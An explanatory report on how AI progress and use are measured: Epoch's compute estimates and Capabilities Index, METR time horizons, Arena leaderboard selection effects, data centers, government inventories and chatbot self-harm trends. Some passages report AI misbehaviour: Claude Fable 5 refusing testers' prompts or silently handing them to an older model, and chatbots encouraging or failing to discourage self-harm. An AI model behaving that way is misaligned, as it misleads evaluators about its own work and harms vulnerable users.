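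Epoch marks some entries as "notable". A model needs only one qualification, such as more than 5,000 citations, more than a million monthly users, or the best result of its time on a recognized benchmark. It can also qualify if its training cost reaches $1 million in 2023 dollars or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater. This threshold rises with spending. If the record stood at $500 million, a model would need to cost at least $5 million to qualify on cost alone. Epoch's staff can also mark models as notable at their discretion. The published rules aren't fully consistent, since Epoch's introduction to the database gives the citation threshold as 1,000 rather than 5,000.

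Software searches the web for new models every week, and staff add others from news coverage, company announcements and academic papers. The most prominent releases usually appear within days, but obscure ones can take months. Coverage is best for language and vision models released since 2018, with 1,801 language entries and 536 vision entries in June. Coverage of audio models is probably less complete. Only 215 entries date from before 2010, and most of those came from textbooks and reviews.

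A chart of the models in Epoch AI's database by year would partly reflect where Epoch had looked. The size of the database is also a poor measure of AI's growth, because some of the apparent increase since 2024 comes from a wider scope. Epoch opened its public data hub that year with just over 800 notable models, and its *Changelog* records that the documentation expanded in July 2025 to cover every model on file.

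### Estimating training compute

The database's most useful figure is training compute, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP). Epoch AI copies the number if the developer publishes it. Otherwise, its researchers estimate it, and Epoch's *Estimation* page describes two main methods.

The preferred method is to count the operations. A language model consists largely of adjustable numbers called parameters, and it reads text in small pieces called tokens. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. During training, software then works backward through the model to find out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more. The total is six:

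training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

If the model reads the same text twice, each token counts twice.

For example, the first transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, had 213 million parameters. Its developers trained it for 300,000 steps with about 25,000 tokens per step, or 7.5 billion tokens in total. The formula gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, while Epoch's more careful layer-by-layer count gives 7.0 × 10¹⁸.

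Most of the difference comes from about 62 million parameters in tables of words, where the model looks up entries without doing arithmetic. Leaving these parameters out of the formula lowers the result to 6.8 × 10¹⁸. Mixture-of-experts models need a similar correction because they use only some of their parameters for each token.

Epoch's other main method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × time × peak speed × utilization

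Utilization is the fraction of peak speed that the chips actually achieve. In large training runs it is typically 30–50%, because chips spend time waiting for data.

OpenAI disclosed that it trained iGPT-L, a version of its 2020 image model ImageGPT, for roughly 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100 chip, equivalent to 100 chips running for 25 days. A V100 can perform 125 trillion operations a second, and a day has 86,400 seconds. Epoch assumed 30% utilization, which gives a total of 8.1 × 10²¹ operations (FLOP). At 50%, the total would be 13.5 × 10²¹. Epoch also had to guess which number format the chips used, since a chip's speed depends on it.

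When a developer reveals too little for either method, Epoch can estimate the model's compute by comparing its benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is known. Using these estimates to study whether more compute leads to better scores would be circular, so Epoch labels them and advises researchers to exclude them from such studies.

Each record has one of three confidence labels, based on a 90% confidence interval. Epoch AI found that training compute had grown by a factor of about 4.2 a year, so the possible errors can also be expressed as months of growth:

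| Label | True value probably lies within | Equivalent growth |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times, larger or smaller | 9 months |
| Likely | 10 times | 19 months |
| Speculative | 31 times | 29 months |

Epoch's estimate of GPT-4's training compute is "speculative" because it relies on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of training. Such an estimate isn't precise enough to tell which of two rival models used more compute. A trend across many models over a decade is much more reliable, because random errors tend to cancel out and the total growth is enormous. But if outsiders consistently overestimated the compute of certain companies' models, more data would not correct the error.

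Missing data can also distort the results. Epoch split the growth in compute into faster chips (1.41 times a year), more chips (1.69) and longer training (1.53). The three multiply to about 3.6, well short of the overall growth of 4.2 times a year. Epoch says the gap arises because each figure is missing for different models.

### Why benchmarks stop working

Benchmarks are meant to measure what a model can do, unlike compute, which measures what went into it. But Epoch AI found that benchmarks tend to "saturate" within one to three years, meaning the best models score so close to the maximum that the test no longer distinguishes between them.

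Some benchmarks now saturate within a year. FrontierMath is Epoch's collection of very difficult mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest set. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on Tier 4 in early 2026. Claude Fable 5, released that June, scored 88%. Later in the year, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reported that the model scored 98% on Tier 4 and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, another test designed to be hard for AI.

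A test's designers can make it last longer by mixing easy and difficult questions. *A benchmark is a sensor*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses the example of a test with 1,000 questions. If all the questions are about equally hard, the test can detect small differences between models near that level but reveals little about any others. Spreading out the difficulty makes the test useful for more models but leaves fewer questions at each level, so the results are noisier.

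### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids relying on any one test by combining many of them. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and resembles one that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. Its formula predicts the score of a given model on a given benchmark:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

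*C* is the model's ability and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. If they are equal, the formula predicts a score of 50%. The predicted score approaches 100% as *C* rises above *D* and 0% as *C* falls below it.

The slope, *α*, determines how quickly a model's benchmark score rises as its ECI score increases. Epoch AI's *Methodology* page compares two benchmarks, ARC-AGI and WeirdML, that both have a difficulty of 145.4. A model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, which has the steeper slope, and about 35 more on WeirdML.

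Software looks for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores at once. It doesn't use release dates, so the steady rise in ability over time isn't built into the method.

This approach can compare two models that have never taken the same test, as long as other models connect them. Three models from Epoch's data show how:

| Model | GSM8K (school mathematics) | Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | ECI |
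|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 54% | – | – | 112 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 92% | 1% | – | 126 |
| GPT-5 | – | 87% | 25% | 150 |

Mistral 7B and GPT-5 have no test in common here, but each shares one with GPT-4. GPT-4 did much better than Mistral 7B on GSM8K, and GPT-5 did much better than GPT-4 on the mock AIME. Adding the two gaps gives the distance between Mistral 7B and GPT-5.

GPT-4 alone would connect the two tests poorly, because it scored near the top of one and near the bottom of the other. Under the formula, the gap in ability between scores of 1% and 2% is more than 17 times the gap between 50% and 51%, so a single lucky answer could change the estimate a lot. The index therefore needs many models with middling scores to connect the tests. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations.

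Epoch now includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, after adjustments such as correcting for guessing. The index can therefore still saturate. A model that scored above 90% on every test would get no rating until someone wrote harder ones.

#### The latest readings

The units of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In September 2026, it found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. These models work through a problem at length before answering. The best models that don't do this had improved by 6 points a year.

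In November 2026, Epoch gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, the highest so far. The September trend line predicted about 168 for that week, with a 90% prediction interval of roughly 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 was about five months ahead of the trend. That suggests faster progress, but one score at the top of the prediction interval is weak evidence of a new trend.

Scores also shift when Epoch adds data and recalculates the index. OpenAI's o3 scored about 144 in an earlier dataset and 147 in the September one, a difference equal to more than two months of progress at the recent pace. Anyone plotting a trend should take every score from the same dataset.

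#### What the index leaves out

A single score can't describe a model with uneven abilities. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models showed roughly the opposite pattern. A highly specialized model can have a low ECI even if it excels at the task it was built for.

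A high ECI doesn't guarantee that a model can do a particular job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

Developers supply some of the index's scores and may report only the flattering ones. Epoch AI tries to limit this bias by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, which publish both good and bad results. Epoch can't prevent developers from training models to score well on popular benchmarks, and it sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively. If so, those models are further behind the leaders than the index shows.

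The same model can score differently on an independent test depending on the instructions and settings. Scores also vary by chance, so Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on some of its tests. Safety measures can also affect scores. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how Fable 5 refused some of the testers' prompts or passed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The testing company Artificial Analysis saw this on about 8% of its tasks. A score that includes those answers reflects what a customer would get, but not Fable 5's own ability.

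Google DeepMind funded the original paper, and two of the five authors were DeepMind staff, but Epoch AI stresses on its *Overview* page that the index is an independent product. Since the index includes DeepMind's own models, it helps that Epoch has published the code.

Another dispute concerns the ECI's scale. Epoch describes it as linear, so a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on it. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the ECI to IQ and objects that the size of each step depends on the statistical model. The objection is sound, because equal steps on the ECI mean equal changes in the odds of a correct answer on a given benchmark, but not necessarily equal gains in usefulness.

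Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the Epoch Capabilities Index began growing nearly twice as fast in April 2024, and that a separate measure, METR's time horizon, began growing 40% faster that October. The essay suggests that both changes could come from the same measurement flaw, because people design benchmarks with current models in mind. Two measures that agree are still better evidence than one, but the second adds less if both are biased toward the coding and reasoning problems developers now focus on.

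### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures their abilities with a "time horizon" based on how long tasks take people. It times skilled people as they complete tasks, mostly in software, and then has AI models attempt the same tasks. For each model, it fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the model's predicted chance of success is 50%.

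If a model succeeds on 90% of ten-minute tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 14% of 16-hour tasks, its 50% horizon is two hours. On the same curve, its 80% horizon is about 25 minutes, which matters more to anyone who needs reliable work. Neither figure measures how long the model itself takes, and it may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

METR's original study, by Kwa and colleagues in March 2025, estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at about 50 minutes and found that the best models' horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, was about 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 6 to 98 hours. METR warned that the model had nearly saturated METR's set of tasks.

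Time horizons are particularly vulnerable to this problem. To find the 50% point, METR needs tasks that a model often fails. If the model completes nearly everything, the curve crosses 50% beyond most of the available tasks, and its position depends on a few of the longest ones. Adding more long tasks takes a lot of work, because somebody has to spend days or weeks on each one to establish how long it takes, and one person's time may not be typical.

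The ECI offers a rough way around this. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the models in METR's data to work out a conversion from ability scores to time horizons, then tested it on the rest. It explained 85% of the variation in horizons (on a logarithmic scale), while the typical single benchmark explained 62%. When the ECI launched, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon.

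Fable 5.2 is 19 points above Opus 4.6, which would mean nearly four doublings. Starting from Opus 4.6's 14.5 hours, that gives a horizon of about 200 hours, or five working weeks. But starting from the two ends of METR's interval gives a range of 84 to more than 1,300 hours. Epoch also described the relationship as it stood at launch, when the best models were more than 20 points lower. The conversion is a reasonable guess at the direction of progress, but it can't replace tests on longer tasks.

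### Voting on Arena

Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It depends on the public, unlike the trackers described so far, which depend on small professional teams. A visitor types in a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the models' names.

Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests. The ratings can't saturate in the usual way, because users can always ask harder questions and a new model can always beat the old leader. But Arena measures which answers people prefer, and they may prefer a friendly, confident answer to a correct one. Its ratings also don't fit the ECI, which needs scores between 0 and 1, so Epoch leaves out Arena's web development contest.

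The main criticism came in April 2025, when Singh, Nan and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models on Arena before releasing Llama 4. A company that tests many versions and publishes only the best result benefits from luck. For example, if 27 equally good versions had ratings with a typical random error of 10 points, the top-rated one would look about 20 points better than it really was. A model with a 20-point lead over another wins only 53% of contests between them, but that lead can raise it several places at the top of a crowded leaderboard.

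The critics also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data from Arena's contests, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third. Developers can use this data to learn what Arena's voters like.

Arena replied that the paper contained factual errors and that it had been open about testing models before release. It also argued that any developer could submit more versions, and that choosing the one people prefer is a legitimate way to improve a product. This defense is fair if the company then releases the winning version, because new votes gradually correct a lucky rating, but it is much weaker if the company releases a different one. Earlier that month, Meta had advertised the second-place rating of an experimental version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation, but had released a different version for download. Arena acknowledged that the labeling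 should have been clearer and changed its rules.

### Volunteer lists of AI results in mathematics

Unsolved problems are harder to saturate than benchmarks and have no answer key that a model could have memorized. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists more than a thousand problems posed by Paul Erdős, a prolific 20th-century mathematician. Volunteers add references, comments and proofs. Terence Tao and other mathematicians keep a public page that records what AI has contributed to these problems. It separates full solutions from partial ones, and new proofs from existing ones that AI found.

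In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, when it had found existing solutions in the literature. Bloom explained that "open" on the website meant only that he didn't know of a solution. Finding a forgotten paper is useful, but it is a different skill from proving something new. Models have since shown the second skill too. GPT-6 Astra had already helped solve long-standing open problems by the time OpenAI released it in 2026.

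The page is much better evidence of what AI can do than of how often it succeeds. People report when a model solves a problem, but few report that it failed on 50 others. Incident databases have the opposite flaw, since they record failures but not successes. Erdős problems also vary widely in difficulty. Some have resisted experts for decades, while others were open mainly because hardly anyone had tried them. Ten solutions in one month may therefore represent less progress than one in the next.

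### The end of Papers with Code

Papers with Code, a free website that started in 2018, was for several years the nearest thing to a shared record of benchmark results. It linked machine-learning papers to their code and ranked models on thousands of benchmarks. Anyone could add or correct a result. Meta, then called Facebook, took over the project in 2019.

The site closed in July 2025 with little warning, and its web addresses began redirecting visitors to GitHub, a code-sharing platform. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, launched a replacement with Meta's support, but it was mainly a feed of popular new papers and did not continue the old leaderboards.

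The closure affected other trackers. Epoch lists Papers with Code among the sources for its model database, and many academic papers had cited the rankings. An open license allowed people to keep copies of the data, so most of the results survived. But a copy can't replace the contributors who kept the rankings up to date, and a leaderboard last updated in July 2025 still lists models from that summer as the best.

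## How is the spread of AI into use recorded?

Ordinary use of AI leaves almost no public record, whereas anyone with access to a model can test it, and some of the harm AI causes reaches the news. Usually only the company that runs a model can see how many people use it and what for. Even that company sees only part of this, because other businesses build its model into thousands of their own products. For example, HubSpot's Breeze, which runs on OpenAI's models, lets businesses set up agents that work with customer records. The people whose records these agents update may never have heard of Breeze or OpenAI's models.

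One early record was *Where in the World is AI?*, an online map of examples by the nonprofit AI Global. Visitors could filter the cases by field, year and whether the AI had been helpful or harmful. Product Hunt's *Where in the World is AI?* (2020) dates the map's launch to 21 November 2020, three days after the Partnership on AI announced the AI Incident Database. AI Global advertised a redesigned version with over 300 cases (*Where in the World is AI?*). Some of these cases came from Charlie Pownall, the founder of AIAAIC, according to Civic Tech Guide (2022), a directory of public-interest technology.

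Unlike incident databases, the map included successes. But its makers picked cases because they were interesting, so the balance of good and bad examples couldn't show whether AI did more good than harm. AI Global later became the Responsible AI Institute, which still has an announcement of the map on its website. It is unclear when the weekly updates stopped, and Civic Tech Guide gives the map's status only as "N/A".

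### AI agents on the market

The AI Agent Index describes products in much more depth. The first edition is *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025). The second, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), examines fewer products more closely. It covers 30 products that were on the market by the end of 2025, chosen from 95 candidates.

A product had to carry out general tasks with little supervision, which in practice meant using software tools at least three times in a row without help. It also had to be prominent, which meant that it had at least 10,000 Google searches, or that its developer was worth at least $1 billion or had joined certain safety or transparency initiatives. None of these criteria measure use, so a product from a valuable company could qualify even if hardly anyone had tried it.

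The researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, from its price to how users can stop it. They relied on public information and corrections from developers, and did not test the agents' behavior.

Staufer and colleagues found no information for 227 of the 1,350 fields, or 17%. For the eight safety fields, the share was 56% (135 of 240). It was highest for agents that automate business tasks (66%) and lowest for chatbots with agent features (44%). They found information in all eight fields for Anthropic's Claude Code, and in one field each for the products from Moonshot AI and Manus. Some developers may have run safety tests and kept the results private, but developers had four weeks to correct their entries, and only four of the 30 entries received substantive comments.

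Nearly all of the 30 agents in the index depend on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, so a fault in one of these model families could affect many products at once. The index can't show how many people it would affect. Website operators can't easily count visits by agents either, since six of the 30 identify themselves much as an ordinary Chrome browser does.

### Data centers seen from above

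Epoch AI tracks large AI data centers through satellite images, building permits and company statements. These buildings can be the size of several football fields, so companies can't hide them the way they can keep user numbers private. Its researchers look for rows of backup generators, an electrical substation and, above all, cooling equipment. Computers turn the electricity they use into heat, so the amount of cooling gives an idea of how much power they draw.

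Epoch AI estimates the cooling capacity of each unit from its type, its size and the number and diameter of its fans. It then calculates the power available to the computers themselves, known as IT power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, researchers counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each, and their model gave a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The cooling water flow listed in a permit implies a capacity of about 212 megawatts.

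Epoch estimates a site's computing capacity by dividing its IT power by the power each chip needs, including the chip's share of the surrounding equipment. If the chip type is unknown, Epoch infers it from the site's owner and opening date. It then converts the result into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips to compare sites with different hardware.

The database covers 96 sites with 15.1 gigawatts of IT power, which is more than New York City's peak demand. The largest by power is a 1,037-megawatt site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Epoch AI lists as Anthropic-Amazon. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis uses less power but has more computing capacity, equal to about 1.1 million H100s.

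Epoch estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Most of the sites are in the United States. As with Epoch's model database, the total partly reflects how widely researchers have looked, so the size of the largest single site is a better guide to growth. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the highest power capacity at any one site has doubled about every ten months since mid-2024, and the highest computing capacity about every seven months. Computing capacity has grown faster because newer chips do more work per watt.

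Individual estimates can go badly wrong. Epoch's model once gave 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin because researchers had mistaken one type of cooling equipment for another. They caught the error because the figure was implausible for a building of that size. Estimating power from cooling equipment doesn't work for Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside. Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch's published method doesn't explain in detail how to analyze the images. Still, outsiders can examine far more of it than of the rival model that the research firm SemiAnalysis sells to companies.

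A more basic limit is that the data don't show how much computing capacity is used for deployment. The same chips can train a new model one week and answer users' questions the next, and the deals through which AI companies rent them are often secret. If capacity doubles, the number of users may have doubled, or developers may just be training larger models.

### What governments report about their own use

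Governments can order their own agencies to list the AI they use. In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget, part of the White House, combines the agencies' lists into one inventory. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) gives a total of 3,611 uses for 2025, of which agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818. Most of the rest were still in preparation, and some had been retired.

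The same article reports a rise of 105% in a year, but Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports 69%. The two start from different totals for 2024. Global Government Forum uses 1,757, which looks like an earlier and less complete count. ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* (2026) gives roughly 2,133, which produces the 69% rise.

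Even 69% probably overstates the growth in agencies' actual use of AI. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425 after it started to include research and development projects, but a spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency's actual use had not changed much (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). Without NASA in either year, the increase is about 51%, and some of that may also reflect more thorough reporting by other agencies.

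The inventory may leave out the AI that government employees use most. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) calls it "impracticable" to require a separate report for every use of AI in off-the-shelf commercial software. Agencies only have to certify that they have such uses, unless a use is "high-impact", meaning that AI is the principal basis for an important decision. An OMB official said that over three quarters of the major agencies had given at least 10,000 employees a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Copilot. The inventory may therefore omit a chatbot with 10,000 users even though it counts a NASA experiment with three. It also entirely excludes the Defense Department and parts of the intelligence community.

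Agencies must also explain how they test and monitor high-impact uses. Brookings found that entries for over 85% of the high-impact uses in operation lacked some of this required information, so the inventory is a better guide to where agencies use AI than to how carefully they use it.

Britain's register is narrower than the American inventory. It covers algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions or interact with the public, according to *Government Departments* (Murray, 2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament. An internal research tool could appear in the American inventory but not in the British register, so we can't tell from their totals which government uses more AI.

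### Usage figures from AI companies

AI companies have the best data on use and choose how much of it to publish. Anthropic's Economic Index is based on samples of what people and businesses ask Claude to do. For its January edition, Anthropic (2026) had Claude answer a fixed set of questions about anonymized transcripts: how complex the task was, how much freedom Claude had, whether Claude succeeded, what skills the task involved, and whether the task was for a job, education or personal life.

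The March edition covered 5 to 12 February 2026, according to Anthropic. A single week can be unusual, and this one coincided with the release of a new model. For the June edition, Anthropic sampled often enough to show hourly patterns. It also reported use of chat and Cowork, its agent for office work, separately from use of the API, through which other companies build Claude into their software.

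Nobody outside Anthropic can check the transcripts, and it is awkward that Claude judges its own success. The index is also much better at showing how use is divided than how much use there is. If coding fell from 40% to 35% of conversations while the total doubled, the number of coding conversations would still rise by 75%.

OpenAI's best-known figure is its number of weekly users, which counts active accounts rather than people. In a 2025 paper on how people use ChatGPT, OpenAI researchers and academic co-authors reported about 700 million weekly users in July of that year, who sent 18 billion messages a week. That is an average of about 26 messages each, though a few heavy users could account for a large share.

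These figures have no common unit. A paralegal who uses ChatGPT at home and Claude at work counts as a user for both companies. If the paralegal asks Claude to summarize five contracts, that is one conversation and arguably five tasks. If the law firm's own software does the same job through the API, it might send Claude dozens of requests with no conversation. Adding users, conversations and requests together would be meaningless, and the lack of a common unit also makes it hard to calculate a rate of harm for chatbots.

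Surveys offer a partial check because they can cover every company's products at once. In mid-2025, the consulting firm McKinsey found that 62% of respondents, from 1,993 companies, worked for organizations that were at least experimenting with AI agents. That figure counts a firm with one small trial the same as one that uses agents everywhere. Staufer and colleagues cite the survey but warn about hype and conflicts of interest in such estimates. The US Census Bureau's regular business survey is more neutral, but the managers who answer it may not know what their employees use. In April 2026, Anthropic began surveying people about how they think AI is changing their work, which transcripts can't show.

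### Driverless cars as the exception

The use of automated vehicles can be measured in miles driven, which is the same unit for every company. Both the miles and the crashes are public for one company, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles. Its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* does not require them to report how far the vehicles travel, but Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily.

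The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, used both sets of data. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), researchers removed duplicates and irrelevant reports from 2021 to 2024, then kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. This left 64 crashes over about 50 million driverless miles:

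64 crashes ÷ 50 million miles = 1.28 crashes per million miles

The rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same places, which implies a human rate of about 4 per million miles.

Waymo has more recent figures, which run through June 2026 and count only crashes in which somebody was reportedly injured:

| | Waymo | Human drivers in the same areas |
|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes per million miles | 0.67 | 3.77 |
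| Crashes over 271.3 million miles, calculated from the rate | About 182 | About 1,023 |

The difference is 841 crashes, or 82%. Waymo has an interest in the result, but its crash counts come from mandatory reports to the regulator, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. IIHS found an 81% reduction in injury crashes in the earlier period. Both results rely on Waymo's own mileage figures.

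The human rate involves more judgment. About 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raises the human figure to compensate. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 and Waymo's advantage would fall, but only to about 74%. Another mistake is to count crashes for people but vehicles for Waymo. American drivers have 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one. A company's record covers only its own vehicles, so 3.3 is the fair comparison, and using 1.9 would make the company look much worse than it is.

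Nobody outside the companies can do this calculation for Waymo's competitors. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise and ten for Zoox, but neither company published its driverless mileage. If Cruise had driven 20 million miles and Zoox one million, Zoox's crash rate would have been four times Cruise's.

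## Does a rising number of incidents mean that AI is becoming more dangerous?

Driverless cars are unusual because outsiders can divide crashes by miles driven. For most other uses of AI, the public sees only a count of incidents. Booth (2026) reported in *TIME* that AI-related incident reports had risen by 50% in a year. That could be because AI had become more harmful, but people may also have used it more or reported its failures more often.

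One equation covers all three explanations:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per exposure × share of harms recorded

Exposure is the number of occasions when the harm could have happened, such as the number of conversations held. Harm per exposure is how dangerous each occasion is. The recorded share depends on whether victims, journalists and editors notice and report the harm, and duplicate entries inflate the share.

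Suppose that use of a chatbot triples in a year. A safety update cuts the harm per conversation to 56% of its old level, and growing press interest doubles the share of harmful conversations that reach a database:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | × 3 |
| Harmful conversations per 100,000 | 100 | 56 | × 0.56 |
| Total harmful conversations | 1,000 | 1,680 | × 1.68 |
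| Share recorded | 1% | 2% | × 2 |
| Recorded incidents | 10 | About 34 | × 3.36 |

The database shows more than three times as many incidents, and total harm has grown by two thirds, even though each conversation is 44% less likely to cause harm. The risk per conversation is the relevant figure for someone deciding whether to use the chatbot, while a health service planning for the consequences needs the total.

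Underreporting doesn't distort a trend if the share of harms recorded stays constant. The count in a database that records 1% of harms every year will rise and fall with the true number. But for recent years, the share always changes. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies*, a chart based on the AI Incident Database (AIID), carries a warning that totals for past years keep changing. Editors are still adding old events, so the latest year usually looks too low compared with earlier ones.

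### Estimating harm and exposure separately

Mengesha and colleagues, who described the six filters between an event and a database, also propose a way to separate greater danger from greater use. An analyst starts with a "monitoring question" in four parts: subject, opportunity, risk event and timeframe. Their main example is about chatbots and self-harm:

- **Subject:** conversations between US users and chatbots
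- **Opportunity:** the user seeks support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm
- **Risk event:** the chatbot encourages these, or fails to discourage them
- **Timeframe:** each calendar year, here 2024 and 2025

The answer depends on how the question is worded. A question about teenagers, or about deaths instead of replies, would need different data, which might show a different trend.

The analyst then estimates harm and exposure for both years, using the best evidence available:

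1. Take the number directly from an authoritative source, such as mandatory crash reports.
2. Combine partial sources, such as a survey and a company's user figures.
3. Ask experts for a plausible range.
4. Abstain if the experts can't agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100.

The result deserves only as much confidence as the weaker of the two estimates. Abstaining can still be useful, because it identifies data that a regulator could ask for.

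Finally, the analyst places the result in one of four categories:

| | Exposure falling | Exposure rising |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm per exposure rising** | Concentrating: find and protect the people still at risk | Escalating: act urgently |
| **Harm per exposure falling** | Receding: continue the current approach | Mitigating: keep monitoring |

"Mitigating" sounds more reassuring than it should. The invented chatbot above would qualify, even though it harmed more people in the second year.

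### Chatbots and self-harm

The incident databases are little help with the self-harm question. After the researchers cleaned up the OECD's entries, only one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. If each case were equally likely to fall in either year, a split at least this uneven would occur more than half the time. Mengesha and colleagues' own procedure is not to infer a trend from a database with fewer than three matches in either period. That rules out both the OECD's database and AIID, which has only two matches for 2024.

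They therefore estimated the numbers from other sources, mostly about ChatGPT. They used ChatGPT's user numbers, its share of chatbot web traffic and the share of its users who are American to calculate that chatbots had about 34 million weekly US users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They applied that percentage throughout, which gives about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

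OpenAI had also published data on how often its models responded badly in such conversations. Mengesha and colleagues turned these into failure rates of about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. The resulting number of harmful conversations is 2.4 million in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The change in harm per exposure is:

(4 ÷ 2.4) ÷ (12 ÷ 4) = 1.67 ÷ 3 = 0.56

The paper swaps the numerator and denominator in this division, but its conclusion is correct. Harmful conversations rose by two thirds while exposure tripled, so the share of conversations that were harmful fell, and the trend counts as mitigating.

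To allow for error, the researchers assumed that the true harm figures were probably within a factor of 2 of their estimates, and the exposure figures within a factor of 1.5. They then drew many random sets of values from those ranges and classified each set. Of these sets, 58.6% were mitigating, 9.8% were escalating and 31.6% could not be classified.

Under the researchers' assumptions, the chance that conversations became safer is at least 82%. The 58.6% is easy to misread as that chance, but it is lower because the researchers apply a penalty for disagreement among the random draws. With these inputs, about 82% of the draws are mitigating, 14% are escalating, and the rest show a change too small to count. The researchers subtract the 14% from the 82%, treat only the difference as classifiable, and divide it between the two categories in the original proportions. Most of the "unclassifiable"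 share comes from this penalty.

#### How much depends on OpenAI's data

The researchers calculated harm by multiplying exposure by OpenAI's failure rate, so dividing harm by exposure gives back the failure rate: 60% in 2024 and an average of about 33% in 2025. If the true number of suicidal users were twice as high in both years, the estimated improvement would be the same. The random draws treat errors in harm and exposure as independent, so they don't test the most important assumption, that OpenAI's failure rates are accurate and apply to other chatbots.

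The result holds up fairly well even if other companies did worse. OpenAI's share of users fell from around 80% to 60% over the two years. If its competitors handled 40% of the relevant conversations in 2025 and still failed in 60% of them, the overall failure rate would be about 44%, still below 60%. Competitors would have had to fail every time to cancel the improvement completely. Even if they had never failed in 2024, they would have had to fail about 70% of the time in 2025 to cancel it.

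Using OpenAI's failure rates is a bigger weakness. The rates come from "challenging" conversations, so applying them to all relevant conversations probably exaggerates the estimate of millions of harmful ones. There are no figures for models before GPT-4o, and users could choose a model other than the default. Models also tend to behave worse in long conversations, and the people in the best-known suicide cases often exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot. The direction of the trend is believable, much more so than the totals.

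An average can also hide worse results for the people most at risk. Most of the high-profile cases involve teenagers, some of whom use companion chatbots designed to agree with them and keep them engaged. Character.AI, the largest such platform, grew from 28 million monthly users in 2024 to 45 million in 2025. OpenAI's data doesn't show whether those users became safer.

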